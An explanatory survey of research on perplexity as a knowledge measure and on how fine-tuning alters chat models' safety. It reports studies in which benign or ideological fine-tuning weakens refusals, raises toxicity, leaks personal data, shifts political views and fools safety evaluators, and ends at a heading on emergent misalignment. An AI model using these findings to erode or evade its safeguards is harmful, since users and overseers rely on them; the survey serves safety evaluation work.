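People often use perplexity on a specialised corpus to estimate a model's knowledge of the subject. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) found in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* that this works for comparing base models but not aligned ones.

They built a more direct test by cutting sentences from academic papers just before a technical term. For example, one sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "Experience", where the next word is "Replay". The score is the rank of the correct token among the model's predictions, averaged over thousands of sentences after discarding the highest and lowest 20%. For artificial intelligence, these scores had a correlation of 0.99 across six base models with results on 281 items that the researchers took from a textbook.

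For economics, one study compared several measures with a set of questions written by Claude. Perplexity agreed well with the question set across base models but gave no reliable signal across the six aligned models. The rank-based scores agreed with it in both groups. There were few models, and the largest had only 8 billion parameters, so the exact correlations should be read with some caution.

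Changes in confidence are one likely reason that perplexity can rise after fine-tuning while the rank of the correct term stays the same. For example, both versions might rank the correct term second, but the base model gives it a probability of 0.3, with 0.4 for its first choice, while the chat version gives it 0.05, with 0.93 for its first choice. The term then adds 1.2 to the base model's total loss and 3.0 to the chat version's. Perplexity also includes common words and punctuation, so a change in general style can outweigh the effect of the technical terms.

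The ranks did show some loss of knowledge, or at least of the ability to complete such sentences. Most base models did better than their aligned versions. The drop was largest for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 1.5B lost less and occasionally improved.

Perplexity was also a poor guide to knowledge when Sharma and colleagues trained the Llama 2 7B base model on a sequence of twelve subjects. The ranks for artificial intelligence improved as training moved towards related subjects, but perplexity followed no clear pattern. So even for a base model, a change in perplexity during fine-tuning doesn't reliably measure a change in knowledge.

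### Fine-tuning both versions on the same text

Li and colleagues published the closest study to a before-and-after comparison of base and RLHF-trained models on specialised text. They measured the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo base models and of versions trained with RLHF, including Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2. The nine corpora they used included scientific papers, recent BBC news and chat transcripts. They then fine-tuned each model on each corpus and measured its perplexity on that corpus again.

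The RLHF versions had worse perplexity before fine-tuning and generally still did afterward. Li and colleagues present the results as charts, so exact figures aren't available. They conclude that the lost ability is at least not trivial to recover, which is a fair reading, although longer training might well close the gap. Their result also fits the Llama 2 figures on WikiText-103, where a small run narrowed the gap but left most of it.

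Domain studies often follow only one version. *BioMamba* (2024) describes base models that were further pretrained on biomedical papers. For the smallest model (130 million parameters), perplexity on biomedical abstracts fell from 9.41 to 8.42. On Wikipedia-style text it fell from 23.09 to 18.76, but the training data included Wikipedia, so this doesn't show that general ability improved. Perplexity on C4, which is general web text, stayed at 26.58.

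*Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (2024) covers only an instruct model, which was trained further on 20 billion tokens that included filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Perplexity on the filings fell, then rose slightly when the researchers merged the further-trained model with the original to preserve its chat abilities, but it stayed below its starting value. Neither study can show whether the other version would have adapted better.

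### A procedure for a small niche corpus

Suppose a researcher has 500 newsletters from beekeeping clubs and wants to know how each version of a model adapts to them. The researcher should remove duplicates, then set aside about 100 complete newsletters for testing. Splitting newsletters in half would put parts of the same article in both the training and test sets, making the results look too good.

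Ideally, the test newsletters should also be too recent to be in the model's pretraining data. *SaulLM-7B* (2024) does this with legal text, using contracts, court decisions and draft laws newer than the models' training data.

The next step is to measure both versions' perplexity on the training newsletters, the test newsletters and at least two general texts outside the training data. This provides a baseline and helps predict how the fine-tuning will go. According to *TuneAhead* (2026), high perplexity under the starting model indicates that the corpus differs from the model's pretraining data. Training on such a corpus typically brings faster early improvement but is less stable.

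Fine-tuning on high-perplexity text may also do more damage to a model's other abilities. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on solutions to programming problems. Human-written solutions had an average perplexity of 4.83 under that model, compared with 1.16 for its own correct solutions. Training on the human solutions lowered its scores on other tasks by 35% on average, while training on its own raised them by 3%.

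The damage almost disappeared when the researchers trained on the human solutions but ignored every token the model had given a probability below 0.4. In a niche corpus, however, those tokens probably include the specialist vocabulary the model is supposed to learn.

The researcher then fine-tunes both versions on the same newsletters with the same settings, preferably with several random seeds, and repeats every measurement. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

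| Text | Base, before | Base, after | Chat, before | Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training newsletters | 20 | 6 | 27 | 7 |
| Test newsletters | 20 | 15 | 27 | 19 |
| General text | 12 | 12.5 | 17 | 16 |

On the test newsletters, perplexity fell by 25% for the base model and 30% for the chat version. Percentages are better than absolute differences because the two versions started from different levels. The chat version improved more but is still worse at predicting newsletters. Its perplexity on general text also fell, which might mean that fine-tuning undid some of its post-training. That would be a good reason to test its refusals again.

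After fine-tuning, the base model's perplexity was 6 on the newsletters it had trained on and 15 on the test set, so it may have memorised some of the training text. The two sets were equally hard to predict before fine-tuning, which means that much of the improvement on the training set doesn't carry over to new text. If perplexity keeps falling on the training set while rising on the test set, training has gone on too long.

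A more direct check is to give the model the first half of a training newsletter and see whether it reproduces the second half. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes this test on a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical text. Passages with lower perplexity after fine-tuning were more likely to have been memorised, but their perplexity before fine-tuning made no difference, so measuring it beforehand can't identify the passages most at risk.

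LoRA seems to limit both memorisation and forgetting. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025), full fine-tuning of GPT-2 on medical conversations gave the best task performance but much more memorisation than LoRA. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on a narrow reasoning task destroyed models' ability to predict general text, while LoRA mostly preserved it. Small Pythia models lost some of that ability even with LoRA, perhaps because the researchers applied LoRA to more of the network.

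Extra training doesn't always improve perplexity on the test set, even without memorisation. *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs* (2024) examines cases where extra training on a subject failed to help models predict new text about it. Results for individual tokens can help explain why. For example, training on high-energy physics improved predictions of "asymptotic" and "projections" but worsened those of "specifically" and "complete".

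With only 100 test newsletters, the perplexity estimates are quite uncertain. The tokens in one newsletter aren't independent, just as repeated answers to one prompt aren't, so the researcher should calculate the confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole newsletters.

### Hateful text

Researchers routinely measure perplexity on hateful text. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open pretraining corpus, reports it for posts from 4chan and Gab, two sites known for extremist content, and for Wikipedia and scientific papers. The purpose is to see how well a model fits many kinds of writing, and lower perplexity counts as a better fit.

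Low perplexity suggests that the model has seen similar text or can generalise to it. It doesn't mean that the model would write such text if asked, because the calculation gives it all the preceding words of someone else's text and it only has to predict the next one.

The opening words matter most for what a model writes, but they hardly affect perplexity. Suppose a hateful reply has 50 tokens and a base model gives each one a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. Post-training cuts the probability of the first token to 0.001 and leaves the other 49 unchanged. The model is now 500 times less likely to begin the reply, yet its perplexity has risen only to

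$$\exp\left(\frac{-\log 0.001-49\log 0.5}{50}\right)\approx 2.3.$$

Higher perplexity on hateful text is not evidence that the chat version is more restrained, since chat versions have higher perplexity on Wikipedia text too. Comparing the rise on hateful text with the rise on neutral text of a similar style would be more informative. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) uses separate toxic and neutral test sets for a similar reason. It concludes that training models to be less toxic also harmed their general knowledge, which perplexity on toxic text alone could not have shown.

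A model with lower loss can also behave worse. Santillana (2026), in *VectraYX-Nano*, trained very small Spanish-language models that differed only in the text used in the first stage of training. Those that started on filtered web text had lower loss at every later stage than those that started on film subtitles, but they scored worse on a conversation test (0.70 versus 0.78 on average, over four seeds). To find out whether a model produces hateful text, researchers have to generate text with it and score the output, as Hawkins and colleagues did.

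## Fine-tuning on a small harmless corpus

Chat-aligned models usually become more willing to answer harmful requests after a short fine-tuning run on harmless data, such as beekeeping newsletters. The size of the change varies widely with the model, the data and the test, and a few models become safer.

### Choosing the starting model

A base model has no safety training to damage. It may refuse some harmful requests, but that depends heavily on the prompt, so anyone turning it into a public assistant has to teach it to refuse. The usual way is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, as *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* does. The right balance is hard to find. The Llama 3.1 8B model that Nguyen and colleagues trained on such a mixture refused more than half of XSTest's harmless questions.

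An instruct or chat version can usually hold a conversation and refuse requests in ways its developer has already adjusted. Further fine-tuning may weaken these refusals.

The choice between the base and instruct versions seems to matter less for capability. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, compares base and instruct versions of a small model after fine-tuning, with and without further pretraining beforehand. The instruct version did better only on coding. The researchers guess that its post-training had taught it new coding skills, but in other subjects had mostly activated abilities the base model already had. They did not compare refusals.

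For an assistant that answers beekeepers' questions, the instruct version is probably the better starting point, provided somebody tests its refusals after fine-tuning. For a model that only has to predict or continue newsletters, the base version is simpler and will probably have lower perplexity.

### Refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, the two sets of ordinary instructions that Fraser and colleagues later used. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images.

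Each model then received 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the percentage that got a 5.

| Model and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
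| Llama-2-7B-chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca raised the number of harmful responses from one to 53. The rates before fine-tuning differ slightly between datasets because each dataset had its own system prompt. In both models, safety consistently fell more on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other subjects. Training Llama with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Meta recommended generally reduced safety further, so some of the risk comes from careless settings.

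Later work shows how much the effect depends on the model and the data. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) trained four instruct models with LoRA for one epoch on up to five kinds of harmless data and measured the average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful prompts. The last five columns show the change in this rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
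|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Fine-tuning on maths barely changed them, while fine-tuning on Dolly lowered every model's rate by at least 26 percentage points. Code had almost no effect on Qwen's refusal rate but cut the smaller Llama's from 78% to 14%, so the subject of a corpus is a poor predictor of how it will affect refusals.

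Each cell comes from a single run. Fraser and colleagues found differences of up to nine points between random seeds, so the maths results could easily be noise, but the larger falls in refusal are too big for that. Even so, some of the responses that replaced refusals may have been useless.

The average also obscures large differences between benchmarks. After training on medical data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. A developer who ran only HarmBench might have released the model without concern.

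Fine-tuning on real customer messages can weaken refusals even more. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of messages from booking support. They prepared three versions of the data: one without personal details, one with them, and one with both personal details and swapped speaker roles. The average rate of strong refusals on SORRY-Bench fell from 42.6% to single digits.

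Safety deteriorated most when the data contained personal details. In those runs, more than a tenth of responses were harmful and leaked these details. The models leaked them even when answering philosophical questions. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but didn't reliably restore refusals.

Choudhari and Singh conclude that removing personal details is a safety measure as well as a legal duty. That seems right, but it is unlikely to be enough, because they report a large shift from refusals to harmful compliance after domain fine-tuning in general. Personal details made the shift more severe.

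### Toxic text after training on Dolly

Fine-tuning may not affect hateful continuations in the same way as refusals. Hawkins and colleagues, whose comparison of base and post-trained models appears above, also fine-tuned six post-trained models on Dolly's 15,000 records, using LoRA for one epoch. They then repeated their test of 2,400 sentence openings. The table shows the percentage of continuations that were toxic.

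| Family | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained, then Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Toxicity rose in every family except Llama 2, where the change was too small to distinguish from no change. Gemma-2B went from about 26 toxic continuations to about 211, although Dolly's creators did not intentionally include any toxic text.

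Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may have been forgetting their safety training or learning from Dolly. Forgetting should move their rates back towards those of the base models, while learning from Dolly should bring all the models to a similar rate. The results fit the second prediction a little better. The six rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before the run and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it, and Gemma-2B ended well above its base model, which forgetting alone wouldn't explain. But the base models' rates were also fairly close together, so one run per model isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

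The Llama 2 result shows the risk of using toxicity as a measure of overall safety, because a model can remain polite while losing many of its refusals. Qi and colleagues trained the same chat model on the same dataset, and its rate of highly harmful answers rose from 0.6% to 12.1%. They updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, which may explain part of the difference.

For each post-trained model, Hawkins and colleagues also tested two popular variants that other developers had fine-tuned and uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Toxicity rose in eight of the twelve variants and fell in the other four by at most 0.3 percentage points. The biggest rise was in a Phi-3 variant trained with ORPO, from 3.5% to 10.0%.

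A variant's purpose didn't predict its score well. On the severe openings, a German version of Llama 3.1 produced less toxic text than Meta's model (5.7% versus 7.2%), while a Chinese version produced more (10.2%). None of the developers had published safety results for their variants, so a user could have learned this only by running a test.

Results for medical models are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical was consistently safer than the models it was built on, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Specialising a model in medicine evidently preserves its safety only in some cases.

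### Following safety through five epochs

Stopping fine-tuning after one epoch may give misleading results. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that safety tests should examine the checkpoint a developer would use, which is normally the one that does best on the task.

They fine-tuned the instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on five datasets:

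- Alpaca, which has no standard measure of success;
- GSM8K, a set of school maths problems;
- Science10k, science questions with written-out reasoning;
- ARC, multiple-choice science questions that the model answers with a single letter;
- BoolQ, reading questions that it answers with "True" or "False".

Fine-tuning each model on each dataset with four LoRA configurations, and saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs, produced 400 checkpoints. Each checkpoint responded to 1,840 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, XSTest and two parts of BeaverTails. Llama Guard 3 labelled the responses safe or unsafe, and for the Alpaca runs the SORRY-Bench evaluator also judged whether the model had complied. Perplexity under GPT-2, an older model, served as a check on the responses' coherence.

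Harm scores generally rose in the first or second epoch and then fell back, while accuracy on the task kept improving. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, and Qwen3-4B, which had started with a high harm score, was safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B was less safe on average. The one-epoch experiments by Qi, Hawkins and Seth may therefore have measured some models near their peak harm scores.

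The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses from the checkpoint with the best accuracy on each task.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original instruct model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

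The score rose in 11 of 16 cases, but by more than three points in only three. Two of those three are the Qwen models trained on ARC, whose scores are misleading.

### When the model answers with one word

After learning to answer ARC questions with a letter, the models often answered harmful requests with a letter too. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on BoolQ, answered "FALSE" when asked to help destroy the evidence of a murder. These responses neither refuse nor help, so they belong with incoherent text in the four-class scheme.

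Llama Guard labelled many of the single-letter responses unsafe. Across the Qwen3-4B checkpoints, harm scores tended to rise with the perplexity of the responses, so some of the apparent harm reflected the model's reduced ability to write normal replies. The SORRY-Bench evaluator would probably misclassify the single letters as refusals, since it counts incoherent text as refusal. A developer could conclude from the same outputs that fine-tuning had ruined the model's safety or perfected it, depending on the evaluator.

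Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the responses alongside their safety. This check is useful but crude, because the perplexity of a one-token reply rests on a single prediction, and repetitive nonsense can have very low perplexity. Reading a few dozen responses would catch both problems. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting the safety questions as multiple-choice questions for a model that will only answer questions in that format.

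The recovery in later epochs is harder to interpret. Refusals might be returning, or the overfitted model might be getting worse at answering harmful questions. Qi and colleagues, who also found that extra epochs didn't necessarily increase harm, suspected the second explanation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues leave the cause open.

Even when a model's responses are coherent, the choice of test can reverse the conclusion about its safety. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on the BeaverTails prompts that the researchers had selected for harmful intent. When the smallest Llama was trained on Alpaca, its harm score fell between the first and fifth epochs while its compliance score mostly rose.

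### Why harmless training weakens refusals

The most common explanation is that fine-tuning overwrites the weights responsible for safety. Seth and colleagues summarise research that locates safety in a small subspace of the weights, which training on an unrelated task can easily disturb. They also cite a 2025 study that disputes this, which found that the updates for safety and capability could not be cleanly separated. If so, the weights have no distinct safety part for fine-tuning to overwrite or for a repair to protect.

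Another possible explanation is that the model learns to answer directly from the format of the data. Alpaca and Dolly consist almost entirely of requests followed by direct answers. If post-training mainly changes the first few words of a reply, a few thousand examples that open with an answer could plausibly change them back. This would explain why fine-tuning on Dolly reduced refusals in all four of Seth and colleagues' models, while maths solutions, which look nothing like a reply to a harmful request, had little effect.

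The style of the answers also matters. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 Instruct models on Dolly's questions, with either the original human answers or new ones written by language models. The 8-billion-parameter model had a median perplexity of 7.0 on the human answers and 1.3 on its own answers, so training on the human answers moved it much further from its usual writing.

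The 8-billion-parameter models still gave mostly harmless responses to plain harmful requests. The exceptions came mainly from the model trained on human answers, and its harmful responses were poorly written. With jailbreak prompts, models trained on synthetic answers also gave harmful responses, which were better written and so potentially more useful to someone with bad intentions.

This qualifies the finding by Wu and colleagues that training on text to which a model already assigns high probability damages its other abilities less. Such text may also preserve the quality of harmful answers. However, a Llama model judged both harm and quality, and Schaffelder and Gatt found elsewhere in the study that Llama models rate their own writing more favourably.

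Experiments with prompt templates offer the clearest evidence that refusals can survive fine-tuning in some form. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that using different templates for training and testing can help preserve refusals. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K for six epochs, with and without Meta's safety prompt, a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful but safe. They tested each version with and without the prompt on maths problems and 400 direct harmful requests. The figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over three seeds.

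| Training prompt | Test prompt | Maths correct | Highly harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain chat | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No fine-tuning | With safety prompt | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Plain chat | Plain chat | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| With safety prompt | With safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| With safety prompt | Plain chat | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| Plain chat | With safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |

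Training and testing with the safety prompt produced the highest rate of harmful answers of any combination in the table. During training, the prompt had come before thousands of maths solutions, so perhaps it stopped working as a signal to be careful. When the researchers trained the model without the prompt and added it only for testing, harmful answers fell to 1.1%, but the maths score also fell by about 3.5 points.

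The same fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 11.0% of the time with one prompt and 1.1% with another, so fine-tuning can't have erased whatever produces refusals, at least for this model and task. Much of the damage appeared only in the format used for training.

### Adding safety examples

The simplest remedy is to include some harmful requests with refusals in the training data. Qi and colleagues mixed different numbers of these safety examples into Alpaca before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. Without them, 31.8% of the model's answers to harmful requests got the top harm score. The rate was 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, all far above the original model's 5.5%. Using 1,000 examples instead of 250 brought no measurable improvement.

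Lyu and colleagues had better results when the safety examples resembled the test, with harmful answers falling almost to zero on standard benchmarks. They also wrote 100 requests that each combined a GSM8K-style problem with a harmful request. The original model complied with almost none of them, but the model fine-tuned on GSM8K often complied, even with safety examples in its training data. Changing the prompt between training and testing reduced compliance here too.

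Safety examples are worth including, but they mostly protect against requests like the ones they contain. A beekeeping assistant needs some worded the way its users would write, such as a request for help poisoning a neighbour's hives. It also needs harmless questions that sound alarming ("How do I kill varroa mites?") paired with proper answers, or it may start refusing such questions.

### Using the base model to protect the chat version

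SafeLoRA, a method from 2024, uses the difference between a model's two released versions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe how it works. For each layer that LoRA has changed, take

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}},\qquad \Delta = BA,$$

where $V$ is the change that post-training made to the weights and $\Delta$ is the change that the new fine-tuning made. The method treats $V$ as defining a "safety subspace" and projects $\Delta$ onto it to get $\Delta'$. If $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ are similar enough, it leaves the update alone. If their similarity is below a chosen threshold, it uses $\Delta'$ instead.

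In two dimensions, suppose post-training moved the weights due east and fine-tuning then moved them 3 units east and 4 units north. The projection keeps the 3 units east and drops the 4 units north. The cosine similarity between the two updates is 3/5, or 0.6, so the method would replace the fine-tuning update with its projection at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5.

SafeLoRA needs no extra data or training, but it needs the base weights, which some developers don't release. The name "safety subspace" is also too narrow, because the difference between the base and aligned weights contains everything that post-training changed, including tone, formatting and the tendency to answer questions.

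Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA on the four tasks with checkable answers. When they chose the most accurate checkpoint for each method, SafeLoRA had a lower harm score than LoRA in 11 of 16 cases and a higher score in the other five.

| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Unsafe, LoRA | Unsafe, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
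| Llama-3.2-1B, Science10k | 55.4% | 47.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, Science10k | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

On GSM8K, SafeLoRA gave the larger Llama model a good trade-off and improved both measures for the smaller Qwen. On Science10k, it lowered the smaller Llama's accuracy by eight points and worsened both measures for the larger Qwen. It also reduced the incoherent one-word answers from the Llama models. SafeLoRA is worth trying, but a developer couldn't have predicted these results from the method's description.

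Seth and colleagues compared several other repairs. Task arithmetic takes seconds and adds a multiple of a "safety vector", again a difference between two sets of weights, to the finished model. It raised the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on legal data from 51.9% to 72.8%. Repeating the fine-tuning with a method that restricts harmful updates gave a refusal rate of 93.6%.

The repaired model refused 93.6% of those prompts on average, more than the original model's 80.3%. It may have become stricter about harmful requests, or it may refuse too much of everything. The average covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show which.

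Repairs can also make a model worse. Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, and its refusals on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. They then tried to repair the model with task arithmetic. At full strength, this cut refusals further, to 13.5%, and lowered accuracy on a medical exam from about 51% to 20.7%. At a fifth of that strength, it raised refusals from 57.5% to 72.0% and left exam accuracy almost unchanged. These are single runs by employees of Lexsi Labs, which offers commercial licences for the software, but the warning against applying the repair too strongly seems sound.

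### Checks before and after the run

Every check should cover both the starting model and the finished one, with the same prompts, judge and settings. For the newsletter model, a reasonable minimum is two sets of harmful requests from different benchmarks, one set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the test newsletters. The checks should use the same prompt format as the deployed model, including any system prompt, because Lyu and colleagues found that results could differ tenfold between formats.

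The developer should also test the checkpoint they intend to release, and preferably earlier ones, because harmfulness can rise and fall during training. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating the fine-tuning as well as the tests. If that is too expensive, the developer should give little weight to a difference of a few points.

General benchmarks can miss problems specific to the model's job. In another case study, Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on a general benchmark of harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that pressed it to discriminate, the share of responses that used a protected characteristic such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Judging by the percentages, this second test probably had only about 24 prompts, and the original model already did badly on it. Still, about seven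 more discriminatory answers out of 24 would matter to a lender.

Safety tests of a fine-tuned model should be in the languages its users speak. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* describes training Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on harmless data in nine languages. Compliance with adversarial prompts rose fourfold in some settings, and the effect depended on both the training language and the test language. General capability scores didn't track these changes, so good results on ordinary tasks can't replace safety tests.

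Privacy needs its own test, particularly if the corpus contains names and addresses, as club newsletters often do. Goel, Emde and colleagues found in *Privacy Collapse* that harmless fine-tuning could make models share personal information inappropriately with other software, or carry it from one conversation into another, while still scoring well on standard safety benchmarks. The training data that caused this included emotional conversations and code that printed its internal variables. The developer could remove members' contact details from the newsletters before training, then ask the finished model for them to check whether it reveals any.

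## Fine-tuning on a small extremist or flawed corpus

Fine-tuning on a small corpus that is harmful, such as a set of extremist manifestos, or merely flawed, such as code with security holes, can have three results. The model may copy the style and views of the text. It may stop refusing harmful requests, as sometimes happens after harmless fine-tuning. Or it may start giving harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to the corpus, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

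### Extremist writing and GPT-2

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment by researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. They fine-tuned GPT-2, which was OpenAI's newest language model at the time, on four collections of writing: right-wing extremist, Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. GPT-2 is a base model, so it had no safety training for the fine-tuning to remove.

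The researchers generated about 50 texts from each model to see whether its output was ideologically consistent. Each text began with the same half-sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The researchers used the last sentence of the output as the next prompt and joined four outputs into one longer text.

They had no good way to score ideology directly, so they measured vocabulary. One test used tf-idf, which finds words that are common in one document and rare in the others. In its usual form, the score for word $w$ in document $d$ is

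$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d)=\text{tf}(w,d)\times\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)},$$

where $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is how often the word appears in the document, $N$ is the number of documents and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number that contain the word. A word found in every document scores 0, however common it is. The top ten words from each fine-tuned model fitted its ideology, while those from the original GPT-2 covered a wide mix of subjects.

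The other test used algorithms that sort texts into topics by the words they share. The outputs clustered clearly by ideology, although in one version right-wing extremism was hard to recognise as a topic.

These tests show that the models picked up the vocabulary of their sources, but not necessarily the views. The four collections also differed in genre and period. The right-wing one included the manifestos of mass shooters, while the Marxist-Leninist one relied on older works such as Mao's *Little Red Book*, so an algorithm could have told them apart without detecting any ideology.

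One right-wing output attacked Christianity for several sentences before returning to its attack on Islam. The researchers thought it was partly based on a passage in Anders Breivik's manifesto that sets out arguments against Christianity to rebut them. The model had apparently reproduced the arguments as if the manifesto supported them.

*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) describes two limits of models fine-tuned on extremist text. The models' output always kept the tone and grammar of a manifesto, and a model fine-tuned on white supremacist text could not easily be changed to produce Islamist text.

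GPT-3, a much larger base model, could imitate a point of view without fine-tuning. It answered questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory neutrally when it had no examples, but like a believer when the prompt included three conspiratorial answers. The views in a base model's output can come entirely from its prompt, so a study of fine-tuning has to use prompts that don't express those views.

### Newer ideological corpora

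A model can learn a forum's writing style from posts whose toxic content has been removed. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to rewrite posts from /pol/, 4chan's politics board, without the toxic content, then fine-tuned Google's Flash 8B on the result. The fine-tuned model's responses read more like a human poster's. A second model used to detect machine-written responses missed 31% of them, compared with 4% of the original model's.

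Fine-tuning on one subject can shift a model's views on many others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were in dry academic prose and contained no slurs or conspiracy theories. The right-leaning data moved the model to the right on most of the other subjects tested, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning data moved it to the left. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed.

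On eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", the original model never gave an extreme answer. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave one 28% of the time, and another model, trained on 100 answers about music in the voice of a conservative country music fan, gave one 51% of the time.

Putting five training examples in the original model's prompt shifted its views in the same direction as fine-tuning, but less. Rewriting the answers in a typical chatbot tone weakened the effect of fine-tuning. Even the "balanced" economics data moved the model to the right, so a control corpus that looks neutral may not be.

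*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) has a better control. It compares versions of Qwen3-8B trained on political text from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, and measures how readily the model adopts a user's position in a debate. The original model and the Wikipedia version were more receptive to left-wing users, while the Grokipedia version was more receptive to right-wing users, especially the radical right.

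Neither study shows how a base model would respond. Graham and colleagues tested only chat models, repeating the result on Gemma 3, and Qwen3-8B is the name of Alibaba's post-trained release. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers Phi-2 and a Mistral model. Fine-tuning helped them represent different political positions, and naming the position in the prompt added little, but the two models come from different families, so they aren't a matched pair.

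Aldahoul and colleagues found that base models tend to give answers near the political centre, while their instruct versions tend to answer to the left of it. Fine-tuning on a right-wing corpus could therefore move the instruct version more simply because it starts further from the corpus's views. A fair comparison would report both the change and the final position.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

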